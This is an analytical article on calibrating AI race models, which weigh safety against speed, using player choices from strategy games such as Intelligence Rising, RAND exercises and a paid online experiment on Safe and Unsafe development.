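# Estimating race-model parameters from players' choices in AI strategy games

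## Race models, the numbers they need, and strategy games as a source

A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals compete for the reward of developing a technology first, and each chooses between developing it faster and developing it more safely. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s. AI race models add the risk that a winner who skimped on safety (or, in some models, any racer who did) causes a catastrophe that ruins the other racers too. The racers are usually AI companies or governments competing for a commercial lead or geopolitical supremacy, and the catastrophe is most often a loss of control over a system more capable than its builders. Researchers use these models to work out when self-interested racers would slow down voluntarily and when a treaty or regulator would be needed to make them.

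A race model's answer depends on its parameters, the numbers a modeller has to set from evidence or by assumption. Some describe the technology, such as how much time careful testing takes. Three describe the racers: how much risk they tolerate, how much they value winning, and how much safety they would trade for speed. Almost nobody has measured these three in the people who run AI companies or governments, and writers on the race rely on conjecture. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for instance, suggests that fear of a rival "could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk" of losing control. That may well be right, but a double-digit risk could be 11 percent or 90 percent, and a race model can give opposite answers at those two values.

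Strategy games are one possible source of better numbers. People already play as AI companies and governments in these games, and some of their choices resemble the ones in the models.

### A simple decision rule

Take an actor with two options, fast (F) and slow (S). Each option gives a probability p of winning the race, and a win ends in disaster with probability r. Let V be the value of winning, meaning what the actor gains by finishing first rather than losing, and let D be the cost of a disaster in the same units. Losing safely counts as zero. An actor who cares only about average results does better going fast if

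p_F(1 − r_F)V − p_F·r_F·D > p_S(1 − r_S)V − p_S·r_S·D.

Each side is the chance of a safe win times V, minus the chance of a disastrous win times D.

Suppose that going fast gives an actor a 70 percent chance of winning, and each win has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster. For going slow, the chances are 40 percent and 10 percent. Going fast then leads to a safe win 49 percent of the time and a disaster 21 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent and 4 percent for going slow. Speed therefore adds 13 percentage points to the chance of a safe win and 17 to the chance of disaster. If V is the value of a safe win and D is the harm of a disaster, going fast is better only if 0.13V is more than 0.17D, which means a ratio D/V below about 0.76. An actor who thinks a disaster is half as bad as a safe win is good should go fast, while one who thinks it is equally bad should go slow.

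The rule also reflects willingness to trade safety for speed. An actor who goes fast accepts 17 percentage points more disaster risk for a 30-point higher chance of winning, and an observer could in principle infer this exchange rate from the choice. The rule also makes a less visible assumption about risk tolerance. It weights payoffs by their probabilities and adds them up, so a gamble and a sure amount with the same average count as equally good. A risk-averse actor would prefer the sure amount and would switch to slow at some ratio lower than 0.76.

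Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model agrees with observed behaviour. Here, that means finding out which side of the cut-off real actors are on. The cut-off depends on the technical parameters. If a fast win goes wrong 20 percent of the time instead of 30, the cut-off rises to 2, and at 40 percent it falls to 0.25. So a modeller has to know what the actors believe about r as well as what they want.

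The rule also omits disasters that follow from a rival's win. Suppose a rival's win has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster for everyone, and going slow raises the rival's chance of winning from 30 to 60 percent. The total risk of disaster is then 30 percent if the actor goes fast and 22 percent if it goes slow. The gap is only 8 points, so the cut-off doubles to about 1.6. If 60 percent of the rival's wins end in disaster, going fast is safer overall (39 percent against 40), and the actor would not slow down however large D is.

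In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), the first actor to deploy and the one who waits face the same expected loss from a disaster. Tan sets their payoffs equal to find the point at which an actor would deploy. The expected loss appears on both sides and cancels, so the size of the disaster, D, has no effect on the decision. But if each actor trusts its own precautions more than its rival's, the gain from deploying first includes D times the difference in perceived safety, so the actors most afraid of disaster have the most reason to hurry.

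How D affects an actor's choice depends on what the actor expects the rival to do. Tan assumes a race already under way, in which the rival will deploy if the actor doesn't. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study an earlier moment, when two countries can both still hold back. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs of the technology exceed the advantage of being first. A large D can therefore discourage an actor from racing, encourage it or have no effect. Inferring D from a choice requires knowing what the actor believed about the rival.

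### Where the models flip

Cut-offs like these appear throughout the literature, starting with its founding model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models n teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

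When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, we can find the equilibrium (the point at which no team gains by changing course alone) by comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds ε to the risk that a win goes wrong, which matters in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and every team takes full precautions once μ reaches en. With two teams and μ = 1, halving e, an assumed number about the teams' feelings, from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

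The scale that Armstrong and colleagues chose also fixes D. Measured from losing safely, V equals e and D equals 1 − e, so at full enmity a disaster is no worse for a team than losing safely.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread through a population as players copy whoever earns more. Unsafe developers move s times as fast as safe ones but face a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is large and can be reached soon, everyone is better off with safe development if p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, but copying leads the population to it only if p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). For a speed advantage of 1.5, those cut-offs are 0.33 and 0.78. Regulation helps when p_r is between them, but below 0.33 it holds back development worth the risk, and above 0.78 safe developers prosper without it. Han and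 colleagues assumed their payoffs (a final prize of 10,000 against 4 per round) and gave the lack of accessible data on the AI race as their reason for turning to theory. Neither cut-off depends on the size of the prize, V, once it is large enough, so a modeller using this model would do better to estimate p_r and s than to seek a precise value for V.

The models of 2026 are more elaborate, and their predictions flip just as sharply. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive work. The paper finds a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above which firms race even though achieving it has negative expected value. In an account by UChicago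 Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors teach, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, but above the same critical number of firms, the effect on safety reverses, and so does the policy advice. That number must depend on how much firms value being first and how much they stand to lose, both of which the model assumes. According to UChicago Harris, the authors start from the beliefs that being first has enormous value and that catastrophe is possible.

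In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster may end all their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The equilibria fall into three regions. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping a safe pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these two values, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

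Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1, and they pick the steepness of the hazard so that it comes out at 0.9. In that example, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3396 if it tries slowing down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing, a difference of 1.5 percent. The values are for drawing the figures and do not describe any firm. The theorem doesn't need them to, but this means the example can't show which region Anthropic and OpenAI are in.

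*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the cost C of losing control relative to that. W is the winner's advantage, which equals 1 when the winner takes all, and σ is the uncertainty about whether the technology can be built and by whom. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the appendix give the following thresholds, above which pausing is better.

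| W | σ | Threshold for C if the rival pauses | Threshold for C if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When W is 1, C equals D/V in the simple rule. In the second row, a government that sets C at 5 would pause whatever its rival did. In the other two rows, it would pause only if it trusted its rival to pause too. A government that sets C at 1 would race in the first row whatever its rival did.

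Roussel and colleagues based the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers and some judgement. They cite median forecasts of around 5 percent for extinction, a later survey in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad, and an older survey's estimate of a 31 percent risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes. They assume values for W and σ. For C, they cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes as signs that governments and the public see the cost as rising. These signs are decent evidence of a rise, but they don't show how high the cost is, which is needed to compare it with the thresholds.

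One model is called "calibrated", but two of its inputs are not measurements. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months. The model uses the reduction in hazard that would make a lab accept one more month of delay, which is very similar to a safety-speed exchange rate. The 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates.

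Gan then assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research. At that share, a month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083, but impatience and disregard for harm to others could explain why labs would turn down a reduction of only about 0.0075. The contest for the prize has to account for the rest, so Gan adjusts the parameter that governs how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds until the model produces the assumed 50 percent. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of the parameter produces that share. The method is sound within its limits, but the behaviour it reproduces is itself an assumption.

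Other authors deliberately leave the numbers open. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set the prize at 1, let the cost of disaster vary from player to player, and compute results for any chosen values. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, shows that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of US–China rivalry could create conditions for cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, tell readers to trust the order of the payoffs in their tables, not the figures. The order is enough to show that a table is a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. But when the outcomes are uncertain, it also matters how much worse the worst one is than the others.

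There is no agreement on how bad doom is relative to how good winning is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold for a feasible agreement to pause at a 10 percent risk of doom if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Its author finds even 99 plausible. A commenter replied that building superintelligence quickly might let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make V, the value of winning, enormous. Neither had any data on what leaders want. A handful of researchers have tried to put empirical numbers into race models by other routes.

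### Two kinds of game

Strategy games about AI come in two forms, which produce very different records. In role-played games such as Intelligence Rising, a facilitator guides people who act as governments or companies and choose largely free-form actions. A player who runs a lab can propose a merger, lobby a president, or start a safety programme and then understaff it, rather than only choosing "fast" or "slow".

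A framed experiment is a controlled game with few options, usually with paid players, that experimenters describe to the players as a real situation such as a technology race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" in each round, with the same speed advantage of 1.5 as Han's earlier model.

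In a framed experiment, the designer fixes the probabilities and payoffs, so the decision rule gives a known cut-off for a player who cares only about average earnings, and each choice falls on one side of it or the other. But V and D are then small sums of money. In a role-played game, V and D are whatever a player imagines a president or chief executive would feel about winning or about catastrophe, which is much closer to what the models lack. However, nobody specifies p and r, so a reckless move could come from a player who badly wants to win or from one who thinks the risk is small. Can a modeller use choices from either kind of game to work out which side of a cut-off the real racers are on?

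## What role-played AI strategy games record

Intelligence Rising is probably the best-documented role-played game about AI. It grew out of free-form exercises that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began running in 2017. A session usually has four to twelve players and takes about four hours, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which helped develop the game. Each turn stands for two years and sessions often cover ten to fourteen years, so a team makes its main decisions five to seven times.

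### How a turn works

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game for four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen.

Each team takes two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of, from bribing a rival's engineers to founding a joint safety institute. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock which others. Some projects lead to more capable systems or new products, and others are safety technologies. A team can keep any of these moves secret. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version in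 which research capacity came in units of "talent", and each unit assigned to a project let the team roll one die for it.

The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using judgement, dice and the teams' scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power. If the US government tries to nationalise a company, for example, the facilitator may make the government pass a check for opposition in Congress.

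The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", the game's term for systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys one rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for the game to end badly.

When the teams have agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator can add a defection check. The facilitator says how easy cheating would be, given the effort the teams put into verification, and secretly asks each team whether it complies or tries to cheat.

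### From actions to parameters

How a team divides its research between capability and safety is evidence of its safety-speed exchange rate. Suppose a team has a 50 percent chance of deploying first and a 40 percent chance that its system turns out unsafe. Moving one unit of research from capability to safety would lower the chance of an unsafe system to 35 percent and the chance of deploying first to 45 percent. The team's chance of a safe win would fall from 30 percent to 29.25 percent, and its chance of causing a disaster would fall from 20 percent to 15.75 percent. If the team refuses to move the unit, it accepts 4.25 points more disaster risk for 0.75 points more chance of a safe win. Under the simple decision rule, and leaving aside disasters that rivals cause, refusing makes sense only if a disaster is less than about 18 percent as bad as a safe win is good (0.75 divided by 4.25).

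Whether a team cheats on a treaty is evidence about V, the value it places on winning. Suppose cheating raises the team's chance of winning by 20 percentage points but carries a 40 percent chance of getting caught and receiving a penalty K. A team that cares only about average results cheats if 0.2V is more than 0.4K, so its choice indicates whether V is more or less than twice K. If cheating also makes a disaster more likely, V has to be even higher for the team to cheat.

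A team's deployment timing gives some evidence of its risk tolerance. A team with a finished system can roll for safety now, or it can spend another turn on safety research while a rival catches up. If two teams face the same odds and have the same V and D, the more risk-averse one should usually wait longer.

An attack on the front-runner is harder to interpret. The attackers may dread losing, which is evidence of a high V, or they may think the leader's system is unsafe, which is a belief about risk. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention both motives.

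### The evidence from 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. At five to seven turns a game, the four teams would have made roughly 900 to 1,200 research allocations and twice as many policy actions. The study reports what three facilitators noticed but includes no data on these allocations and actions.

The three facilitators also helped to design the game, and they wrote the paper with a fourth author, Alexander Saeri. After a session, the facilitator could fill in a form describing the early, middle, late and final stages and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured, such as espionage or agreements between states. The facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games, so around 15 games, and perhaps more, have no written summary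 of either kind.

To prepare the study, Saeri gave each facilitator a digest of their own forms. Each then listed the storylines and behaviours that kept coming up, and the three sorted their lists into clusters together. Making separate lists first was a sensible precaution, but the facilitators acknowledge that they had been swapping lessons for years, so their agreement does not amount to three independent observations. They are also likely to remember a dramatic betrayal in the last ten minutes better than a treaty that everyone quietly kept.

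Some of the patterns come partly from the game's design. The designers set the game up so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, and they made technology advance faster than they expected it to. The finding that governments react too slowly is therefore weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The patterns that are relevant to the race parameters depend less obviously on the design, but each is hard to quantify.

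Companies in the game usually spent most of their research capacity on capability. As the final system came within reach, they rushed to fill in the missing safety technologies, or tried to get governments to pay for them. This pattern may well reflect a willingness to give up a great deal of safety for speed, but it could also reflect a plan to grow first, since the companies also favoured projects that increased their research capacity. Suppose a team has four units of research per turn and can double its capacity by giving up one turn's work. Over three turns, it could do 12 units of safety research by working on safety every turn, or 16 by doubling its capacity first. If early safety work has no other advantage, a team that cared only about safety would do none in the first turn. To tell that team from a reckless one, a modeller would need to know how it divided its research in every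 turn and how the rules make safety research affect the final roll.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. In those that did, at least one team usually defected, typically one with a lot of research capacity. This doesn't mean that most teams defected. If four teams sign a treaty and each has a 16 percent chance of defecting, at least one will defect in half of all games, even though about five out of six decisions are to comply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many teams complied, and a modeller needs the number that complied as well as the number that defected to estimate V.

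No team ever delayed deploying the final system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost all games and many of the players knew the safety arguments well. Of the study's results, this is the closest to a count. Faulty memory is unlikely to explain it, because a team that stopped at the last moment would have been memorable.

If every team deploys, though, a modeller can at most estimate a limit on how risk-averse the teams were, because every team was on the same side of its cut-off. Even that requires knowing the odds the teams faced, and the facilitators differed in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe. Teams also often reached the final system on the last turn, when they could no longer use the time gained by delaying.

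Some players did give up speed earlier in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list pausing before artificial general intelligence among the actions that often prevented a catastrophe, though they call it perhaps less realistic. They don't say how many games included a pause. A modeller who used only the final deployment decisions would wrongly conclude that players never slow down for safety.

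In "quite a few games", the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. The attacker was usually a government allied with a company, and a typical attack was a cyber operation to halt the leader's project or steal the technology. The paper doesn't give the number of attacks or the number of runners-up who could have attacked but chose not to.

### A minimal log

Most of the data a modeller needs existed during the games. Teams handed in their allocations and facilitators rolled the dice. Online players used Google Slides and Discord, and in-person players opened the game's files on laptops or phones. A usable log would have one row per team per turn, or 20 to 28 rows for a typical game. The example entries below are invented.

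| What to log | Example | Why a modeller needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Session, facilitator, turn and team | Game 12, facilitator B, turn 5, first company | Choices within a session influence one another |
| Research capacity and its division | 10 units: 8 on capability, 2 on safety | Safety-speed exchange rate |
| The team's own estimates before the dice | 50% chance of deploying first, 40% chance that the system is unsafe | Separates beliefs from preferences |
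| The odds that the facilitator used | Unsafe on a 1 or 2 on a six-sided die | Shows whether the team's beliefs were accurate |
| Each signatory's answer to the defection check | Complied, with a 30% chance of detection | Value of winning |
| Deployment decision and the alternatives | Deployed, could have waited one turn | Risk tolerance |
| Secret moves | 3 of the 8 capability units hidden | Shows what the team does when it expects no one to see |

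The published study contains none of these entries in a format that a modeller could use. The forms describe some of the same events, but as narrative. A ranking of how prominent espionage was can't show what a particular team gave up for speed.

Facilitators are least likely to already have the team's own estimates, and the other entries are hard to interpret without them. Someone also has to decide whether each policy action, such as a merger between two companies, counts as speeding up or slowing down. Two people could classify the actions separately and compare their answers. Each row would describe a choice that two or three teammates negotiated, so any estimate from it would apply to the team and not to one person.

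### The wargamer's trilemma

Stopping a tense negotiation to ask players for probabilities would improve the log but probably harm the game. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, call this kind of conflict the wargamer's trilemma. A designer wants analytical utility (the game isolates and measures the behaviour in question), contextual realism (it resembles the real situation) and player engagement (the players care what happens), but improving one tends to weaken another.

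Realistic detail makes it harder to tell which feature of a game caused a choice, but removing too much of it may also remove whatever drives the real decision. Players also fill in missing detail themselves. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation that Reddie and colleagues worked on, players treated a large unlabelled country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe.

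Realism can also make a game dull. Having players choose rations and uniforms for thousands of troops would make a war game more realistic, but they would soon stop paying attention.

Simpler games are often easier to analyse, and each additional option increases the number of sessions a researcher needs. But players who find a game too simple may choose carelessly, in which case the data are easy to analyse but mean very little.

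Two war games about cyber conflict show different design compromises. In the International Crisis War Game, experts act as a national security cabinet and respond to a scripted adversary. Every group faces the same crisis except for the feature the researchers vary, which makes groups easy to compare, but nothing the players do in the first round changes the second. In Island Intercept, players act as the United States and China and choose from cards that list their cyber capabilities. They have a live opponent and can win, but they may play a caricature of either country, and the details on the cards may influence their choices.

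Intelligence Rising is closer to Island Intercept, with even fewer limits on what players can do. Its designers tried to shorten it, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that "it just doesn't work" (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). He also said that people in online games tend to lose interest or work on their emails. It seems to take four hours of free-form play in person to make players care, but this format also makes sessions hard to compare.

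Too much freedom, like too little, can lower choice precision, which is how reliably players pick the option with the higher payoff. Avin and colleagues found that the growing list of research options overwhelmed some players, who then picked at random or settled quickly for something good enough. In the early free-form games, the facilitators deliberately encouraged unlikely moves. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten was to be something the player thought had only a 10 percent chance of happening. This is a good way to explore surprising futures, but a modeller who took those moves as evidence of what presidents or chief executives want would get the wrong answer.

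A designer who wanted estimates could add controlled choices to a free-form game without simplifying the rest of it. The defection check is already one such choice, since every signatory secretly answers the same question with the same two options. A facilitator could handle deployment the same way, by stating the odds that a system would be safe if deployed now or one turn later, then recording every team's answer. This would take a few minutes and leave the rest of the game unchanged. Sessions would still differ, because each team would come to the question with a different history.

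### Other games in 2025 and 2026

Many more people have played AI strategy games since Gruetzemacher and colleagues finished collecting their material. The research organisation RAND runs two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises, in which players respond to a sudden AI crisis. By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, his team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. The number of sessions has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page. The AI Futures Project reports in AI 2027, its scenario of rapid AI progress, that it has run its own exercise more than 30 times. Its players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who are among the people whose preferences are needed for a race model.

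*Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four sessions of an exercise about a cyberattack by AI agents that no one controls. Between 11 and 14 people acted as the president's senior national security advisers. Notetakers wrote down the discussion, and analysts searched the notes for issues that divided the players and for capabilities and plans the players wished they had. The notes suit RAND's purpose, which was to prepare for crises. But the team adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions and left the search for trends across a larger number of sessions for later.

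These reports are better than the Intelligence Rising study at showing why players preferred one action to another. Smith and colleagues found that players wanted an assertive response if China was behind the attack, but rapid cooperation with China if a rogue AI was. Their choice could therefore reverse even if their goals stayed the same.

A second *Infinite Potential* report, by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), comes closer to a race model. In six sessions, players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months, and later that a US company claimed to have reached it already. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding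 with China. The more a player believed in a lasting first-mover advantage, the more seriously they considered steps that could destabilise relations with China.

This is almost the decision rule in words, with V on one side and the risk of disaster on the other, and it supports the way race models frame the choice. But the report's main findings don't include the number of players on each side, the probabilities the players had in mind or how much advantage the second group would have given up, so they can't supply a value for any parameter.

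As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published players' individual decisions from a role-played AI strategy game. The round-by-round choices to which a modeller could fit a race model come from a much simpler game, the paid experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han.

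## A paid experiment on safe and unsafe development

People in a race might take risks because the risks look small, because they like risk, or because a rival is gaining on them. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment meant to separate these explanations. It is part of *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a Teesside University project started in 2023 to test theories of AI races on paid players.

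### The game

The players came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. Each played a company racing against a stranger's company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

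The round payoffs follow from the earlier model of Han and colleagues. The two companies divide 4 units per round in proportion to their speed, and a company that plays Safe pays 1 unit for its precautions. Two Safe players earn 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one plays Unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6. An Unsafe move earns 1.4 units more than a Safe one, whatever the rival does.

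The prize was much larger, at 100 units (£2) for the company that had gone further by the end of the race, or 50 units each for tied companies. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. After the race, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent risk. Tied players each faced the risk too, but losers faced none.

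In the simple decision rule, the value of winning, V, is about 100 units here. The cost of disaster, D, is small because a winner who suffers a setback ends up with nothing, while a loser ends a nine-round race with only 5 to 17 units. A setback also never harms the rival. The experiment can therefore show how people treat a risk to their own winnings, but it has no equivalent of a catastrophe far worse than losing.

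Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles on a coin flip, a standard way to measure risk aversion. The first and safest gamble paid 28 units for certain, and the sixth and riskiest paid either 2 or 70. The average payoff rose from 28 units for the first gamble to 36 for the fifth and sixth, so anyone who picked one of the first four gave up some average earnings for more certainty. The most common choice was the third gamble, which paid 20 or 44, so the typical player was fairly risk-averse.

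### When going fast pays

Let p be the maximum risk of a setback. Suppose that each player makes the same move in every round of a nine-round race. Their expected earnings are then:

- 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each if both play Safe
- (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p) each if both play Unsafe
- (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p) for an Unsafe player with a Safe rival
- 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for a Safe player with an Unsafe rival

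These give three cut-offs for a player who cares only about average earnings. Two Safe players earn more than two Unsafe players if p is above 0.132 (1 − 59/68). Against a Safe rival, playing Safe earns more than playing Unsafe if p is above 0.515 (1 − 59/121.6), and against an Unsafe rival, only if p is above 0.921 (1 − 5.4/68).

| Maximum risk | Safe, with a Safe rival | Unsafe, with a Safe rival | Safe, with an Unsafe rival | Unsafe, with an Unsafe rival |
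|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best by making the same choice as the rival.

The better choice at 60 or 90 percent depends on how likely the rival is to play Unsafe. A player should switch at the point where Safe and Unsafe have equal expected earnings. At 60 percent, Unsafe pays better if the rival has more than a 32 percent chance of being an always-Unsafe player. At 90 percent, Unsafe pays better only if that chance is above 97 percent. A player who puts the chance at 50 percent should therefore play Unsafe at 60 percent and Safe at 90.

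These cut-offs differ from those in Han and colleagues' earlier model, partly because faster developers in that model reach the prize sooner. In the experiment, the race ends at a random time, so speed affects only who wins.

Players could also mix the two moves, which makes their choices harder to interpret. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays Safe. A player who plays Unsafe once in nine rounds wins by half a step with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. This player earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

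If the rival always plays Unsafe, a player who plays Safe in the first round and Unsafe in the other eight finishes half a step behind, keeps 16.6 units and faces no risk. Playing Unsafe in all nine rounds would lead to a tie and expected earnings of only 6.8 units. The cautious strategy here is therefore to lose on purpose, even though this means playing Unsafe in eight of the nine rounds.

### Two failed predictions

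Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Players | Average share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 0.640 |
| 60% | 105 | 0.558 |
| 90% | 136 | 0.564 |

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60. But people played Safe almost equally often at both levels, although the incentives to do so were much stronger at 90 percent.

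The researchers added the 10 percent version later. Many players in the other two versions had opened with Unsafe and then reacted to their rival, which the original model had not predicted. The researchers revised the model, and the new one predicted a clearer difference at a lower maximum risk. The difference did appear, which gives the revised model some support because they had made the prediction before collecting the new data.

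However, the 10 percent version also ran after the other two had finished, from November 2024 to July 2025, and 69 percent of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the version with a 60 percent maximum risk and 43 percent in the version with a 90 percent maximum risk. The simple test that finds a significant difference treats the two players in a pair as independent, even though they influenced each other. In a regression that adjusts for players' backgrounds and accounts for the pairing, the difference is no longer statistically significant. It is probably real, because players' incentives differed in the same direction, but its size is very uncertain.

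The caption to the paper's chart of these averages wrongly describes Unsafe play as significantly higher at 60 and 90 percent than at 10. The tables show the opposite, as do the signs of the test statistics in the caption, so a modeller should use the tables.

The other registered prediction was that players' choices of gamble would be related to how often they played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant relationship in any version of the game. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect. If a player who chose the safest gamble would play Unsafe half the time, the standard error in the simplest regression implies that a player who chose the riskiest gamble would play Unsafe between 40 and 57 percent of the time.

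Risk tolerance may still matter in a race. One choice among six gambles is a crude measure, and losing to a stranger may feel different from losing a coin flip. The rules of the game also weaken the connection, because a cautious player who falls behind can play Unsafe without any risk. But the result is a reason to be wary of measuring risk aversion with a lottery and putting the number into a race model. The same people played the lottery and the race, for the same currency and within the same 20 minutes, and their lottery choices still didn't predict how they played the race. Fernández Domingos and Han note that similar measures are also weak predictors of cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

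### Reacting to the rival

After both predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Suppose two players in a level race both played Safe in the previous round, and one of them has a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe next. According to the main regression, that chance would be about 65 percent if the rival had played Unsafe instead.

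The paper also reports a weaker result from a regression of the type the researchers had registered in advance. In the same situation, the player's chance of playing Unsafe rises only to about 57 percent, and the effect just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The two regressions differ even more on the effect of players' own last moves. In the main regression, a player's own last move hardly predicts their next one. In the registered regression, it is the strongest predictor, and its effect is negative. If the rival last played Safe, a player who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe has only a 35 percent chance if their own last move was Unsafe. That would mean players tended to alternate. The paper's main text calls a player's own last move an unreliable predictor, while the supplement calls it the most robust one and describes the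 two regressions' results as consistent.

The two regressions probably disagree because the registered one gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, while the main one uses a common baseline. If some pairs are consistently more reckless than others, a common baseline can make players seem to repeat their own moves and copy their rival's more than they do. But the software paired strangers, so if partners behave alike, it is probably because they reacted to each other, and a separate baseline for each pair removes part of that effect from the estimate. The true effect of a rival's move may therefore be between the two estimates.

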